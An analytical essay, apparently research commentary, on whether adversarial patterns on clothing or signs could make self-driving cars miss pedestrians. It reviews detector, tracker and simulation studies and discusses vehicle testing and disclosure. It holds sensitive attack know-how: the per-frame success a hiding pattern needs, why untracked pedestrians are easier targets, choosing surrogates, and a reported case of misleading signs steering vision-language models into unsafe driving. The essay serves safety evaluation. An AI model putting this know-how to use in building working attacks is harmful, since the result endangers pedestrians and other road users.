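Daylight would be the best condition for testing an evasion pattern. In AAA's tests, the Accord, Camry and Malibu avoided the dummy in all 30 of their daytime runs, so repeated failures with a patterned shirt would stand out. At night, the Malibu hit the dummy in standard clothes in four of five runs, at speeds from 11 to 39 km/h. A team that dressed the dummy in an evasion pattern and made only one night run with the Malibu would probably have counted the pattern as a success even if it did nothing.

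The pattern would also have to work from much further away than most clothing studies require. In night runs with the dummy in standard clothes, the Camry warned the driver when the dummy was 21 to 24 metres away and started braking at 12 to 14 metres. The longest detection gap Cao and colleagues recorded covered only the last four metres, by which point a car like the Camry would already have been braking hard.

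Patterns often transfer between open detectors, and two patterns hid a stop sign from a production car, so some production cars would probably lose track, for at least a few frames, of a person wearing the right pattern. It seems much less likely that one shirt made on an open detector would cause most cars to drive into a pedestrian in daylight. A few dozen runs with a dummy in a patterned shirt and in ordinary shirts of similar colours could prove either estimate wrong.

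## What happens between a missed detection and a failure to brake

A car can still brake for a pedestrian its detector misses in one frame, because the decision doesn't depend on that frame alone. The detector may find the person in the next frame, a fraction of a second later. The software may also still be tracking the person from earlier frames, or have a radar echo from the same spot. Carmakers rarely publish how these parts work together, so most of what outsiders know comes from open driving software and simulators.

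### Two seconds at 40 km/h

At 40 km/h a car covers 11.1 metres per second, so it travels about 22 metres in the last two seconds before it reaches a pedestrian. A camera running at 30 frames per second captures 60 frames in that time. The table is for a pedestrian standing two metres to one side of the camera's path.

| Time left | Distance | Frames left | Height in the image | Angle from straight ahead |
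|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 22.2 m | 60 | 1× | 5° |
| 1.5 s | 16.7 m | 45 | 1.3× | 7° |
| 1.0 s | 11.1 m | 30 | 2× | 10° |
| 0.5 s | 5.6 m | 15 | 4× | 20° |

A car travelling at 40 km/h needs 10.3 metres to stop under firm braking (6 m/s²). If the detector finds the pedestrian again only when the car is closer than that, the car will still hit them, though more slowly. Whether the car can stop therefore depends on about the first 32 of the last 60 frames and all the frames before those. If the detector would normally find a person at 50 metres, the pattern has to work for about 107 frames to prevent the car from stopping in time, while the person's image grows almost fivefold.

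The detector can pick up the pedestrian again at this stage if anything lifts the score above the threshold, such as a turn of the body, a fold in the fabric or a change of light. Extra frames of the same view help much less, because a pattern that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in a nearly identical one. Detectors that process several frames together have more information to use. *SABER* (2025) cites earlier findings that this generally makes them more robust to flat patches, as does converting camera images into a bird's-eye view of the road.

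### How long the car keeps track of a lost pedestrian

A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into a path for each object, which the car needs to predict where the object is going. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019, a different team from the one that developed FTE) describes the usual design. The tracker predicts each object's next position from its last known position and speed. It then looks for a new box that overlaps the prediction and uses that box to correct the estimate.

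The tracker starts a track only after detecting an object in several consecutive frames, which filters out false boxes. It deletes the track only after the object has gone undetected for a longer run of frames, which bridges short gaps. One published recommendation is 0.2 seconds to start a track (6 frames at 30 frames per second) and two seconds to delete it (60 frames).

With these settings, a pattern must hide an already tracked pedestrian for 60 frames in a row, the time a car at 40 km/h takes to cover the last 22 metres. Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack needs a success rate of more than 98% per frame, which no attack had achieved at the time. Even that may not be enough, because if frames were independent, a pattern that worked in 59 out of 60 on average would hide the person in all 60 only 36% of the time.

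The attacker's task is much easier if the car has never tracked the pedestrian, because the car needs six detections in a row before it has a track to act on. Suppose a pattern hides the person in 60% of frames, again independently. The chance of six consecutive detections somewhere in the last 60 frames is only about 13%, so the car would usually not start a track. The same pattern would have practically no chance of deleting an existing track. Someone who steps out from behind a parked van would therefore be at greater risk than someone the car was already tracking when the pattern took effect.

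Jia and colleagues say that real systems usually use smaller values, and they also tested settings of two frames to start a track and five to delete it. At 40 km/h, a car travels less than two metres in five frames, so the 60% pattern would often make the tracker lose the person. The tracker would then need two detections in a row to pick them up again, which would take about nine frames, or 0.3 seconds, on average. An outsider who doesn't know a car's settings can't tell which of these situations applies.

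A track that continues through missed detections is only an estimate of where the person is. If a pedestrian waits at the kerb and then steps out while the pattern hides them from the detector, the tracker will continue to place them at the kerb.

An attack can also exploit the tracker. Jia and colleagues designed patches that remove the true box and create another slightly to one side, which gives the track a false direction. When the detector recovers, the true box no longer matches the track, and the tracker has to start a new one. With the recommended settings, the object would be missing for another 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 40 km/h travels 2.2 metres. Fooling three consecutive frames was enough nearly every time, whereas hiding the object for three frames worked at most 25% of the time. However, this was a white-box attack tested on 20 selected clips of recorded video, and it targeted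 vehicles rather than pedestrians.

### When a single detection is enough

If a single detection is enough to make the car respond, as with road signs it remembers, a hiding attack has to work every time, while an appearing attack has to work only once. Suppose the car has ten opportunities to detect a pedestrian, and a pattern has a 90% chance of hiding the person each time. If the outcomes are independent, the pattern hides the person all ten times with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An appearing attack with a 10% chance of working each time succeeds at least once in ten opportunities with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

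Successive views of the same person are correlated because they share the same light, clothing and background, so a pattern that fools the detector at one opportunity is more likely to fool it at the next. In the table below, a correlation of 0.5 means that all ten opportunities share one outcome in half of all approaches and have independent outcomes in the other half.

| Correlation between opportunities | Hiding attack works all ten times | Appearing attack works at least once |
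|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 79% | 21% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% |

Correlation thus helps the hiding attack and hurts the appearing attack. The tests on production cars suggest that this correlation can be strong. Each combination that Wang and colleagues tried gave the same result in all three drives. If the opportunities were independent, some combinations would probably have given mixed results, unless the chance of success was close to zero or one.

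Correlation can't rescue a pattern that almost always fails at some distance, however, since one detected frame there is enough.

Wang and colleagues used the same logic in a formula for traffic signs. They divide the approach into short stretches, each long enough for the car to register a sign. A hiding attack must succeed in every stretch, so they multiply its success rates across them. An appearing attack needs to succeed in at least one, so they multiply its failure rates and subtract the product from one. They applied the formula to white-box attacks on open detectors. The RP2 pattern hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but the formula gives a success rate of 6.6% per approach. For SIB, the corresponding figures are 87.1% and 45.1%.

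The formula can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. SIB's white-box hiding attack was about three times as successful as its appearing attack when counted by frame, but the appearing attack succeeded 87.6% of the time when counted by approach, nearly twice as often as the hiding attack. The formula probably understates the success of hiding attacks and overstates that of appearing attacks because it treats the stretches as independent.

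### Cars that remember signs

A single detection is enough for some production cars to keep acting on a traffic sign after it is hidden. Wang and colleagues parked each of their four test cars, showed it a sign for one or three seconds and then hid the sign. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past where the sign had been, and repeated each condition three times. Cars C2, C3 and C4 behaved every time as if the sign were still there, while C1 never did.

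In what Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation, the car keeps a detected sign in memory until it has passed the sign's position, however long that takes. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a lost object for less than three seconds. The longest wait in the experiment was 60 seconds, so the claim that time makes no difference goes somewhat beyond what they measured.

Wang and colleagues suggest that this memory may be a major reason only 6.67% of their attack combinations worked on the cars. The explanation is plausible, but if memory were the main protection, C1 should have been easier to attack than C2. Instead, both successful patterns worked only on C2.

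This comparison is too small to rule out a protective effect from memory. C1 may have a better detector, which would hide any benefit that C2 gets from memory. Even if the two cars were equally vulnerable, both successful attacks would be on C2 about 23% of the time by chance. How the researchers scored the drives may also matter. If a brief display of the stop sign on C1 counted as a detection, the attack had to work throughout the approach on that car too, whether or not it had memory.

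A better test would use a single car and vary how many chances it has to detect the sign. The researchers could cover a patterned sign until the car was 30, 20 or 10 metres away. If memory defeats the patterns, the patterns should work more often when the car has less time to see the sign. Uncovering an ordinary sign at the same distances would show how often the car misses a sign only because it appeared late.

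This kind of memory may not apply to pedestrians. A sign doesn't move, so its stored position stays correct. A car that stored a pedestrian's position for a minute would brake for empty crossings and could still miss the person, who had walked somewhere else. For people, the tracker's memory is probably what matters, and it lasts a few seconds at most. Even two seconds of memory, though, covers the last 22 metres of an approach at 40 km/h.

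### Radar, lidar and obstacles without a label

Radar and lidar should still register a person in patterned clothing. The car may then brake for someone the camera missed, if it can start tracking an object from radar or lidar alone. If it uses those sensors only to refine what the camera has found, the car may still miss the person.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an open design of the second kind in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*. The design locates the centres of objects in the camera image and matches radar readings to those centres. If the camera network finds no centre for a pedestrian, there is nothing to match that pedestrian's radar readings to.

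In the same study, Zhou and colleagues tested five other open camera-radar systems, two that detect objects and three that estimate distances, by corrupting one sensor's input at a time. Moderate blur or lens distortion in the camera images caused severe errors, even though the radar data were intact. Corrupting the radar data had less effect. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the systems' heavy reliance on detailed camera features and to how the systems filter and weight the much sparser radar readings.

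This is evidence against assuming that a second sensor makes a car safe, but we can learn little from it about patterned clothing, because blur affects the whole image while a pattern covers part of one person. The IIHS reflective-strip tests are more relevant to pedestrians, since at least one of the cars that failed to slow had radar.

*Dynamic Deception* cites a more direct case, in which Tong Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked Transfuser, an open driving agent that combines camera and lidar data. They put a pattern on a simulated pedestrian's clothes, aiming to make the agent speed up until it hit the pedestrian. *Dynamic Deception* criticises the set-up as unrealistic because the pedestrian stood still in the middle of the road, facing the car. The case is still a reason to doubt that adding lidar always protects against a printed pattern.

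Attacks designed to defeat several sensors have generally needed more than a printed pattern. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes a 3D-printed object whose shape misleads both camera and lidar. Another design combines a coloured patch, smooth metal that deflects radar, and reflective surfaces that interfere with lidar. These properties would be hard to build into an ordinary T-shirt.

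Some driving stacks also estimate which parts of the road are clear, or how far away each part of the scene is. These estimates can reveal an obstacle without classifying it as a person. A pattern optimised only to lower the "person" score would not necessarily make the road look empty, so these estimates could be an effective safeguard.

A free-space estimate is a less reliable backup if it shares camera features with the detector, since a pattern that disrupts those features could affect both. The pedestrian-pattern studies mostly measure the detector's boxes and scores, so they don't show how often this happens. The system may also respond less strongly to an unidentified obstacle. A system designed to be cautious slows down for a person at the kerb who might step out, but it has less reason to slow down for an unidentified object beside the road.

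### From the planner to the brakes

The planner uses the tracked objects and their predicted paths to decide how the car should move. It can't respond to a pedestrian who is missing from all its inputs, but slowing down for another reason, such as a junction or a second person whom the detector has found, can make up for the miss. Some newer driving models have no separate detector, but *Off the Rails* (2026) found that optimised patches still raised their collision rates in tests on driving logs.

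Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is usually the last automatic safeguard. It can detect a pedestrian that the rest of the system missed if it has its own sensor or detector, but if they share a camera detector, both can fail together. AEB also requires strong evidence before braking, because an unnecessary emergency stop can cause a rear-end collision. A detection may therefore be enough to trigger a warning but not braking, as the Tesla's daytime runs in AAA's tests suggest.

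A late detection is still useful. Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h and the pattern stops working eight metres from the pedestrian. If the car immediately brakes at 6 m/s², it hits the pedestrian at about 19 km/h. If it first needs six frames to start a track, the impact speed is about 26 km/h. A study that counts only collisions would treat both cases as complete failures, although the pedestrian's chances of survival are much better than at 40 km/h.

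### Simulated drives with stop signs and T-shirts

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how often fooling a detector leads to a driving failure. They printed stop signs with patterns from earlier papers, filmed them along a real road from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often open detectors found the sign at each distance. All five researchers later worked on the tests with production cars.

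Next, they ran a simulated car with a tracker, a planner from Baidu's open driving software Apollo, and standard speed and steering controls. They removed the sign from the detector's output as often as the real detectors had missed it. The five attacks had hidden the sign in about 45% of frames on average, and the best attack had hidden it in 71.2%. But the car never ran the stop sign in ten drives at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

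The patterns mostly worked at distances that didn't matter for braking. At 30 mph the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLOv3 still detected the sign with the SIB pattern in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker registered the sign in time for the car to stop. Redesigning the attacks to concentrate on the distances that matter for braking raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points.

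How hard the car braked also affected the outcome, because a car that brakes harder can detect the stop sign later and still stop in time. In one set of tests at 35 mph, the tracker started a track after three frames and deleted it after five. The original FTE attack made the car run the sign in half the drives when it braked gently, at 3.4 m/s², but in none when it braked at 6 m/s².

The result of zero applies only to stop signs. In the same study, the researchers also digitally added Xu and colleagues' 2020 T-shirt pattern to filmed pedestrians. The simulated car often hit the pedestrian, even with the original pattern. Each figure below is based on ten drives.

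| Detector and pattern | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, original | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLOv2, redesigned | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLOv3, original | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| YOLOv3, redesigned | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLOv5, original | 0% | 10% | 60% |
| YOLOv5, redesigned | 70% | 80% | 90% |

On average, the car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of drives with the original pattern and 82% with the redesigned one. Speed made a large difference because a faster car has to detect the person from farther away to stop in time. The original pattern hid the person from YOLOv3 in 75.7% of frames between 20 and 25 metres, but in only 3.8% between 10 and 15 metres. At 25 mph the car needs about 10 metres to stop, so it could still brake in time when YOLOv3 detected the person again. At 35 mph it needs about 20 metres, so it could not.

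These are the strongest published results for the claim that patterned clothing could make a car hit someone, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The attacks were white-box, so the study doesn't measure transfer to other detectors. The simulated car relied on a camera alone. The paper also gives no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, which matters most for YOLOv2. That detector failed to find even an unaltered stop sign beyond 20 metres, so it may have missed distant pedestrians even when they wore ordinary clothes.

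The simulation also removed detections at random within each range of distances, as if frames were independent. Real misses probably come in clusters, which make a tracker more likely to lose a pedestrian. But detections would cluster too, making the tracker more likely to start a new track. The true collision rates could therefore be higher or lower than the simulated ones.

*Security of Camera-based Perception for Autonomous Driving under Adversarial Attack* (DiPalma, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gave an earlier sign that a pattern can affect the whole system. The researchers put a patch on the back of a simulated lorry and drove a car running Apollo towards it. The car stopped for a lorry with an ordinary patch but failed to detect the one with the optimised patch. This was also a white-box attack on a camera-only system, and the researchers report no success counts.

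### Movement and persistence in CARLA

*Dynamic Deception*, from February 2026, tests how long an error has to last before the car acts on it. The researchers used the driving simulator CARLA and SimLingo, an open driving agent that interprets images with a language model. They made an appearing attack on YOLOv5 by hiding a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia. They put the picture on one pedestrian's T-shirt or split it between two pedestrians' shirts. The resulting failure was an unnecessary stop, so the study is only indirect evidence about a failure to brake.

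A single patterned pedestrian never made the car stop in ten drives, whether standing still or walking. Two pedestrians standing still never made it stop in ten drives either. When the two walked beside the road at about the car's speed, it stopped in five of ten drives. Their movement kept the pattern in view for longer, and the car repeatedly detected a stop sign and slowed before the junction.

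The effect of movement is convincing. Across the six versions of the two-person test with a picture or half a picture on the clothes, the car stopped in 18 of 60 drives when the pedestrians walked and in none of 60 when they stood still. The effect of the optimised pattern is much less certain. The car stopped in five of ten drives with the pattern, three with the plain flower and one with ordinary clothes. If the pattern added nothing to the flower, a difference at least this large in the pattern's favour would still occur about one time in three.

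The plain flower also shows that the optimised picture lost much of its advantage in transfer. On YOLOv5, the surrogate, the optimised picture produced a false stop sign 32.57% of the time and the plain flower 0.66%. With two walking pedestrians, SimLingo reported a stop sign about 22 times per drive with the optimised picture and 23 times with the plain flower. The attack may have worked on SimLingo mainly because a red flower looks somewhat like a stop sign.

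SimLingo was the only one of 27 available agents that stopped properly for real stop signs, so the researchers couldn't repeat the test on another agent. It often reported stop signs near the junction even when no pedestrians were there, which may have made it easier to stop.

The pedestrians in this test walked alongside the car, so its view of the pattern changed slowly. When someone crosses in front of an approaching car, their image grows and shifts until the car stops or reaches them. A hiding attack has to keep working through these changes for as long as the car could still brake.

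## What outsiders can learn about a carmaker's detector

A researcher who drives a rented car past a printed pattern usually doesn't know what network the car runs, which images the maker trained it on or what detection threshold it uses. Wang and colleagues, who tested sign patterns on four production cars, write that commercial systems are closed by default and that there is no effective general way to reverse-engineer them. A carmaker that bought its detector from a supplier may also know only some of these details.

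### Why the target is hard to identify

You can't reliably identify a car's detector from its brand. Many carmakers buy camera systems from suppliers such as Mobileye, an Israeli company that sells chips with the software that runs on them. Rival brands can therefore use closely related detectors, and two models from the same brand can use unrelated ones. The Chinese supplier DeepRoute.ai claims to have delivered its driving systems in more than 250,000 production vehicles (*DeepRoute.ai Presents 40B Vision-Language-Action Foundation Model at NVIDIA GTC 2026*, 2026). If a pattern fooled the detector in one of those vehicles, an outsider wouldn't know which other cars to check.

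A car model's cameras, supplier or software can also change from one year to the next, and makers adapt their software to the signs and rules of each market. Downloaded updates can change a car without a workshop visit. In *A New Era for NIO* (June 2026), Beresford enthusiastically described an update from the Chinese carmaker NIO as a move to end-to-end control, in which a neural network handles driving as well as perception. If the description is right, a test of the previous version may reveal little about the new one.

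Publishing research takes much longer than updating software. Wang and colleagues tested cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years and presented their results in February 2025. A carmaker that updated its detector every two months would release six versions in a year. A test result applies to the version in the car on the day of the test, and the model year alone doesn't identify that version.

### Talks, filings, teardowns and tests

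Conference talks by company engineers are among the most detailed public sources, but they go out of date quickly. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, gave a talk in June 2023, *[CVPR'23 WAD] Keynote* (2023). Its topics included object prediction and "occupancy networks", which estimate what parts of the space around the car are filled. His October 2025 talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), was billed as Tesla's first structured technical account of its end-to-end system. Someone who had chosen a surrogate to resemble the system in the first talk would probably have had to reconsider after the second.

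In slides from a Waymo talk, *ML at Waymo*, Tsui (2026) presents a block diagram in which one part of the model combines the data from all the car's sensors and outputs objects, but the diagram doesn't include the weights or the threshold.

Company research papers give more detail, though not necessarily about the software in the cars. Waymo published a paper on a driving model called EMMA, but Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that EMMA was a research prototype, not the system in Waymo's robotaxis. Supplier announcements have a similar weakness. DeepRoute.ai's gives the size of its new model as 40 billion parameters, but the company had already delivered the 250,000 vehicles when it presented that model, so the announcement doesn't establish what network those vehicles run.

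Regulatory filings are more reliable because companies have a legal duty to be accurate. A recall report in the United States must describe the defect, the affected vehicles and the remedy. But it usually describes what the car does wrong, and an outsider can seldom work out from that what network the car uses.

Crash investigators can learn more because they may obtain the car's own records. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, US investigators found that its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. Tests from outside can't provide this kind of detail, but the findings took about 20 months to become public and concerned an experimental system.

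First reports of a crash contain far less information. In October, Walford (2026) wrote in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that a Tesla had struck and killed a pedestrian on Interstate 80 in California, reportedly while in Full Self-Driving mode. Readers can't tell from such a report whether the system detected the person, or even whether it was switched on.

In a teardown, engineers take the hardware apart and can identify the cameras, the main chip and any radar, and often the supplier. The network is harder to get at because it is data stored on the chip, but outsiders can sometimes reach it. Tencent's Keen Security Lab examined the internals of a Tesla's driver-assistance computer. *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot* (Schneier, 2019) brought that work to wider attention. An examination like this covers only a single maker's software at the time it was done.

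Most outsiders have to rely on behavioural tests, varying what they show the car and recording how it responds. These tests can reveal a lot, such as the memory for signs that Wang and colleagues discovered. But a dashboard doesn't show the detector's output directly. If a speed limit never appears, the detector may have missed the sign, or a later step may have discarded a correct detection.

Open driving stacks let researchers look at every step, and three of them often stand in for commercial systems:

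- openpilot, from the American company comma.ai, is a driver-assistance system that owners can add to many ordinary cars.
- Apollo comes from the Chinese technology company Baidu, which also runs robotaxis.
- Autoware is the work of a non-profit foundation and its members.

A failure in openpilot matters because people drive with it, but it has few users compared with the systems that carmakers install. Baidu's robotaxis may not run the code that Baidu publishes. Results from open-source driving software are most useful for showing how a missed detection affects the later steps, and much less useful for predicting whether a particular car's detector will miss anything.

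### The argument from shared ancestry

Researchers have little direct knowledge of commercial detectors, so they have to infer how these systems behave. Some argue that carmakers start from the same published designs and images as everyone else, so the flaws of open detectors probably carry over. The best-known version of this argument comes from a study of fairness, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023). Li, Sarro and colleagues ran eight open detectors on 8,311 street images and compared how often they missed different groups of people. The miss rate was 19.67 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and 7.52 points higher for dark-skinned people than for light-skinned people.

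None of the eight detectors came from a production car. Jie Zhang, one of the researchers, acknowledged in King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) that carmakers don't release the details of their software. But Zhang argued that they usually build it on the same open systems, so "we can be quite sure that they are running into the same issues".

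The team revised the study in 2024, and the results changed noticeably. The table gives the share of each group that each detector missed. The first four detectors are general-purpose, and the other four were designed to detect pedestrians.

| Detector | Adults | Children | Light-skinned people | Dark-skinned people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.64% | 42.47% | 5.21% | 3.80% |
| RetinaNet | 14.36% | 44.33% | 8.33% | 4.44% |
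| Faster R-CNN | 5.24% | 26.06% | 5.91% | 3.30% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.12% | 26.57% | 5.21% | 3.04% |
| ALFNet | 36.62% | 53.47% | 42.55% | 43.98% |
| CSP | 37.74% | 50.42% | 61.38% | 64.77% |
| MGAN | 33.58% | 46.53% | 52.94% | 54.88% |
| PRNet | 44.69% | 61.25% | 59.65% | 59.44% |
| Average | 23.75% | 43.89% | 30.15% | 29.71% |

The age gap remained. It averaged 20.14 points and was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image set. The average skin-tone gap fell to 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant. Three detectors still had a significant skin-tone gap, but they missed light-skinned people more often. So the skin-tone gap, one of the two flaws that Zhang attributed to carmakers' software in 2023, no longer appears even in the average for the open detectors.

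Whether production cars have the same age gap depends on what causes it. Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they take up less of the image, and found that undetected pedestrians tended to have small bounding boxes. If size is the cause, any camera-based detector would have similar trouble, whoever designed it. A production car that missed children more often than adults would fit Zhang's prediction, but that would not be evidence that its detector was derived from an open one.

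The skin-tone argument had a different weakness. King's College London attributed that gap mainly to public image collections, which contain more light-skinned people. If the data cause the flaw, a carmaker that trains open software on its own recordings won't necessarily have the same flaw. The study doesn't address whether its results extend to closed commercial systems. Its discussion of possible weaknesses covers the labels, the choice of detectors and images, and the fairness measures.

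The open detectors also differ greatly from one another. Cascade R-CNN missed about one adult in 20, while PRNet missed nearly nine times as many, so anyone who predicts a carmaker's results from open detectors has to specify which ones.

Some evidence suggests that commercial detectors are based partly on published designs. Li and colleagues write that Apollo uses the YOLO series. An unofficial analysis, deepdatamininglearning's *Tesla Perception Stack & Its Research Lineage*, traces the perception network described by Tesla back to published components, including DETR and the RegNet family of backbones. This reconstruction is plausible, but Tesla hasn't confirmed it.

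Carmakers can now also build on an open driving model. The chipmaker NVIDIA has released Alpamayo 2 Super, a model with 34 billion parameters that takes video from up to seven cameras and plans the car's path. Anyone can download the weights. Companies need no further permission to distil the model (train a smaller one to reproduce its outputs) and sell cars that run the smaller model. Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis* describes this as an alternative to building a model from scratch.

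How much a commercial detector has in common with public models depends on what its maker reuses. A detector with a published architecture that is trained from scratch on private images shares only the design, while one that starts from public pretrained weights also shares learned features. A detector distilled from a public model is trained to imitate a model that outsiders can attack with full access to its weights. It would be useful to test whether patterns made to fool Alpamayo also fool smaller models distilled from it, and researchers could do this without any carmaker's help.

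### The reply, and what would settle the dispute

The case against the ancestry argument is that carmakers train on private recordings, adapt their networks to their own chips, and may process several cameras and successive frames together. Most of the attacks in the sign tests failed, which also counts against the argument, but two worked, so a pattern made on an open system can still fool a closed, privately developed one.

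Both sides could be partly right. A commercial detector may be just as easy to fool as an open one but require a different pattern. It would then share the open detector's general weakness, even though most patterns made to fool the open detector would fail against it.

The most direct test would be to run the same patterns on a carmaker's detector and on open detectors, one frame at a time, with unoptimised patterns of similar colours as controls. That requires the carmaker's cooperation. Without it, an outsider could still learn something about a single car by trying many patterns on a test track.

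Suppose that 40% of patterns made on open detectors would fool a car's detector if it were closely related to them, and 5% if it were not. A team makes ten patterns independently and decides in advance to count two or more successes as evidence of a close relationship. The team will miss a real relationship about 5% of the time and wrongly infer one about 9% of the time, so ten patterns would separate these two possibilities fairly well. A real test would need more patterns, because real success rates may fall between 5% and 40%, and patterns made on similar open detectors tend to succeed or fail together.

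If patterns made on one family of detectors kept fooling a car while patterns made on others failed, the car's detector would probably have something in common with that family. In the sign tests, the two patterns that fooled the vulnerable car were made on different families, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, so the results don't show which one its detector resembles.

Testing Zhang's prediction about children would be easier because it needs no patterns. A team could compare how a car responds to child-sized and adult dummies, first at the same distance and then at distances where both are the same height in the camera image, such as 20 metres for a 1.2-metre child and 30 metres for a 1.8-metre adult. If the car still detected the child less reliably when the image heights matched, size alone would not explain the gap.

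### When there is no separate detector

By 2026, several companies were describing systems that don't depend on a separate detector in the usual way. A modular driving stack passes a list of objects from one part to the next, but an end-to-end system is trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a path for the car. Training adjusts every part of the network to reduce driving errors, including the parts that process images. A vision-language-action model also includes a language model, which can reason about the scene in words.

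Tesla has gone furthest in its public statements. According to Understanding AI, it replaced its modular code with an end-to-end design, although Elluswamy said the modular approach had been "so much easier to debug". In a post that the blog qwagrox quotes, he argued that the boundary between perception and planning is "ill-defined", but acknowledged that most other developers still used modular systems. Wayve, a British company, trains a single model for the whole driving task.

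Other companies combine the two approaches. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts are trained together but still produce explicit objects and road features. Mobileye appears to have kept a modular system with end-to-end perception inside it, though the source is a forum discussion that quotes the company, *AI in Tesla's FSD/Robottaxi and Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"* (2025).

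*VLA与端到端博弈再起，自动驾驶又行至十字路口？* (2026), an article in the Chinese automotive newspaper 中国汽车报, reports that recently launched cars with end-to-end systems and cars with vision-language-action models have both been popular in China. It also warns that engineers have trouble locating the cause when an end-to-end system makes a mistake. All these descriptions come from the companies or the press, and outsiders can't easily check how closely they match the software in the cars.

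The change affects what counts as a successful attack on the detector. In a system like Waymo's, a researcher with access could still count how often a pattern removes a pedestrian from the list of objects. But the parts of Waymo's model also exchange learned embeddings, which are long series of numbers that carry more information than the boxes do. The planner might therefore slow down for a person who is missing from the object list. It might also fail to slow down for a person who is on the list, if a pattern left the box in place but disturbed the embeddings that the planner uses.

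If the network outputs only a driving path, success has to be measured by how that path changes. One option is to run the same scene twice, with the pedestrian in a patterned shirt and in a plain one of similar colours:

effect of the pattern = planned speed at the pedestrian with the pattern − planned speed with the plain shirt

If the car plans to stop for a person in the plain shirt but to pass the same spot at 15 km/h when the person wears the patterned one, the effect is 15 km/h. Repeated runs without an attack would show how much the planned speed normally varies. This measure is closer to what matters for safety than a count of missing boxes, but it doesn't show whether the network failed to detect the person or detected them and planned the wrong speed.

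End-to-end driving also makes transfer harder to predict. A pattern made on YOLO lowers a "person" score, but the target may have no such score. Transfer then depends on whether the pattern also raises the target's planned speed near a pedestrian. It might, because both networks need features that distinguish people from the background. But the link is less direct than between two detectors, so an attacker would probably do better with an open driving model as the surrogate. The pattern might also have to fool a separate detector used for automatic braking.

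Misleading text on signs can make models that read text fail in a new way. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes a study with Johns Hopkins University in which such signs led general-purpose vision-language models to make unsafe driving decisions. The researchers used driving photographs and a small robot car, not a production car.

### Who benefits from secrecy

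Carmakers have good reasons not to publish their detectors. Publishing the weights would give every attacker white-box access, and keeping them secret gives the carmaker time to fix a weakness before others learn of it.

Secrecy protects least against a determined attacker who can rent the right car model and try patterns on it. It does more to stop people who have a pattern but no way to test it.

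Cryptographers generally design systems to stay secure even if an attacker knows everything except the key, because a leaked key is easy to replace. A detector has no equivalent of a key. Every car with the same software version has the same weights, so a single leak would expose all of those cars until the next update. Retraining would change the weights, but if some weaknesses come from features of the training images, the new version might well have them too.

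Secrecy about a carmaker's detector hinders independent testers more than attackers. An attacker needs only one pattern that works and doesn't have to understand why others failed. Testers want to know how often the car fails, which component is responsible, and whether other models have the same fault. Tests of the car's behaviour answer the last two questions poorly.

Anonymous results, like those of the sign tests, also limit what outsiders can learn. Wang and colleagues reported their findings to all the makers concerned, which gave the maker of the vulnerable car a chance to fix it. But people who own one of the five models on the team's list can't find out whether theirs is the vulnerable one.

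Another team checking the result might have to test all five models. If none failed, the team couldn't tell whether the first result had been a fluke, the new patterns differed from the old ones, or the maker had fixed the fault in an update.

Some teams, including those behind the three sign attacks, don't release their code, so the attacks can be as hard to obtain as the names of the cars. This secrecy also has a reason, since someone could use a working published pattern on a real road. But if both the car and the pattern are secret, nobody else can repeat the experiment.

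Software security offers a partial solution. Researchers commonly give a company a fixed period, often 90 days, to fix a fault before they publish the details. Under a similar rule for cars, researchers could withhold the car model's name until a fix was available, then publish it with the software version they tested. The period would need to be longer than for most software, because some owners have to visit a workshop for an update and others never install it.

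Makers could also publish some facts at little risk, such as the software version in each car and whether automatic braking shares a detector with the rest of the driving stack. Naming the backbone and its pretraining would do much to settle the argument about ancestry, but it is riskier because it would also help an attacker choose a surrogate with the same backbone. A maker could reasonably give those details only to official testers, in confidence.

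## How adversarial robustness of perception should be tested

A pattern that fools a car's detector proves that the detector has a weakness, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the detector is robust, because a different pattern might have worked, especially one optimised with access to the detector itself. This limits what outsiders can conclude from testing a production car, since they develop all their patterns on surrogate models.

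A detector's vulnerability is the success rate of the best pattern anyone could make against it, so each tested pattern gives only a lower bound. If a pattern hides people in 60% of trials, the vulnerability is about 60% or more. A pattern that hides nobody gives a lower bound of zero, which doesn't show that the detector is safe. The older patterns that *AdvReal* tried on YOLOv12 worked far less often than its new one, so a tester who had only the older ones would have thought the detector much safer than it was.

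Even a white-box attack gives only a lower bound on a system's vulnerability, though usually a tighter one than a transferred attack gives. In tests by Cao and colleagues, transferred patches were sometimes more effective than the white-box patch.

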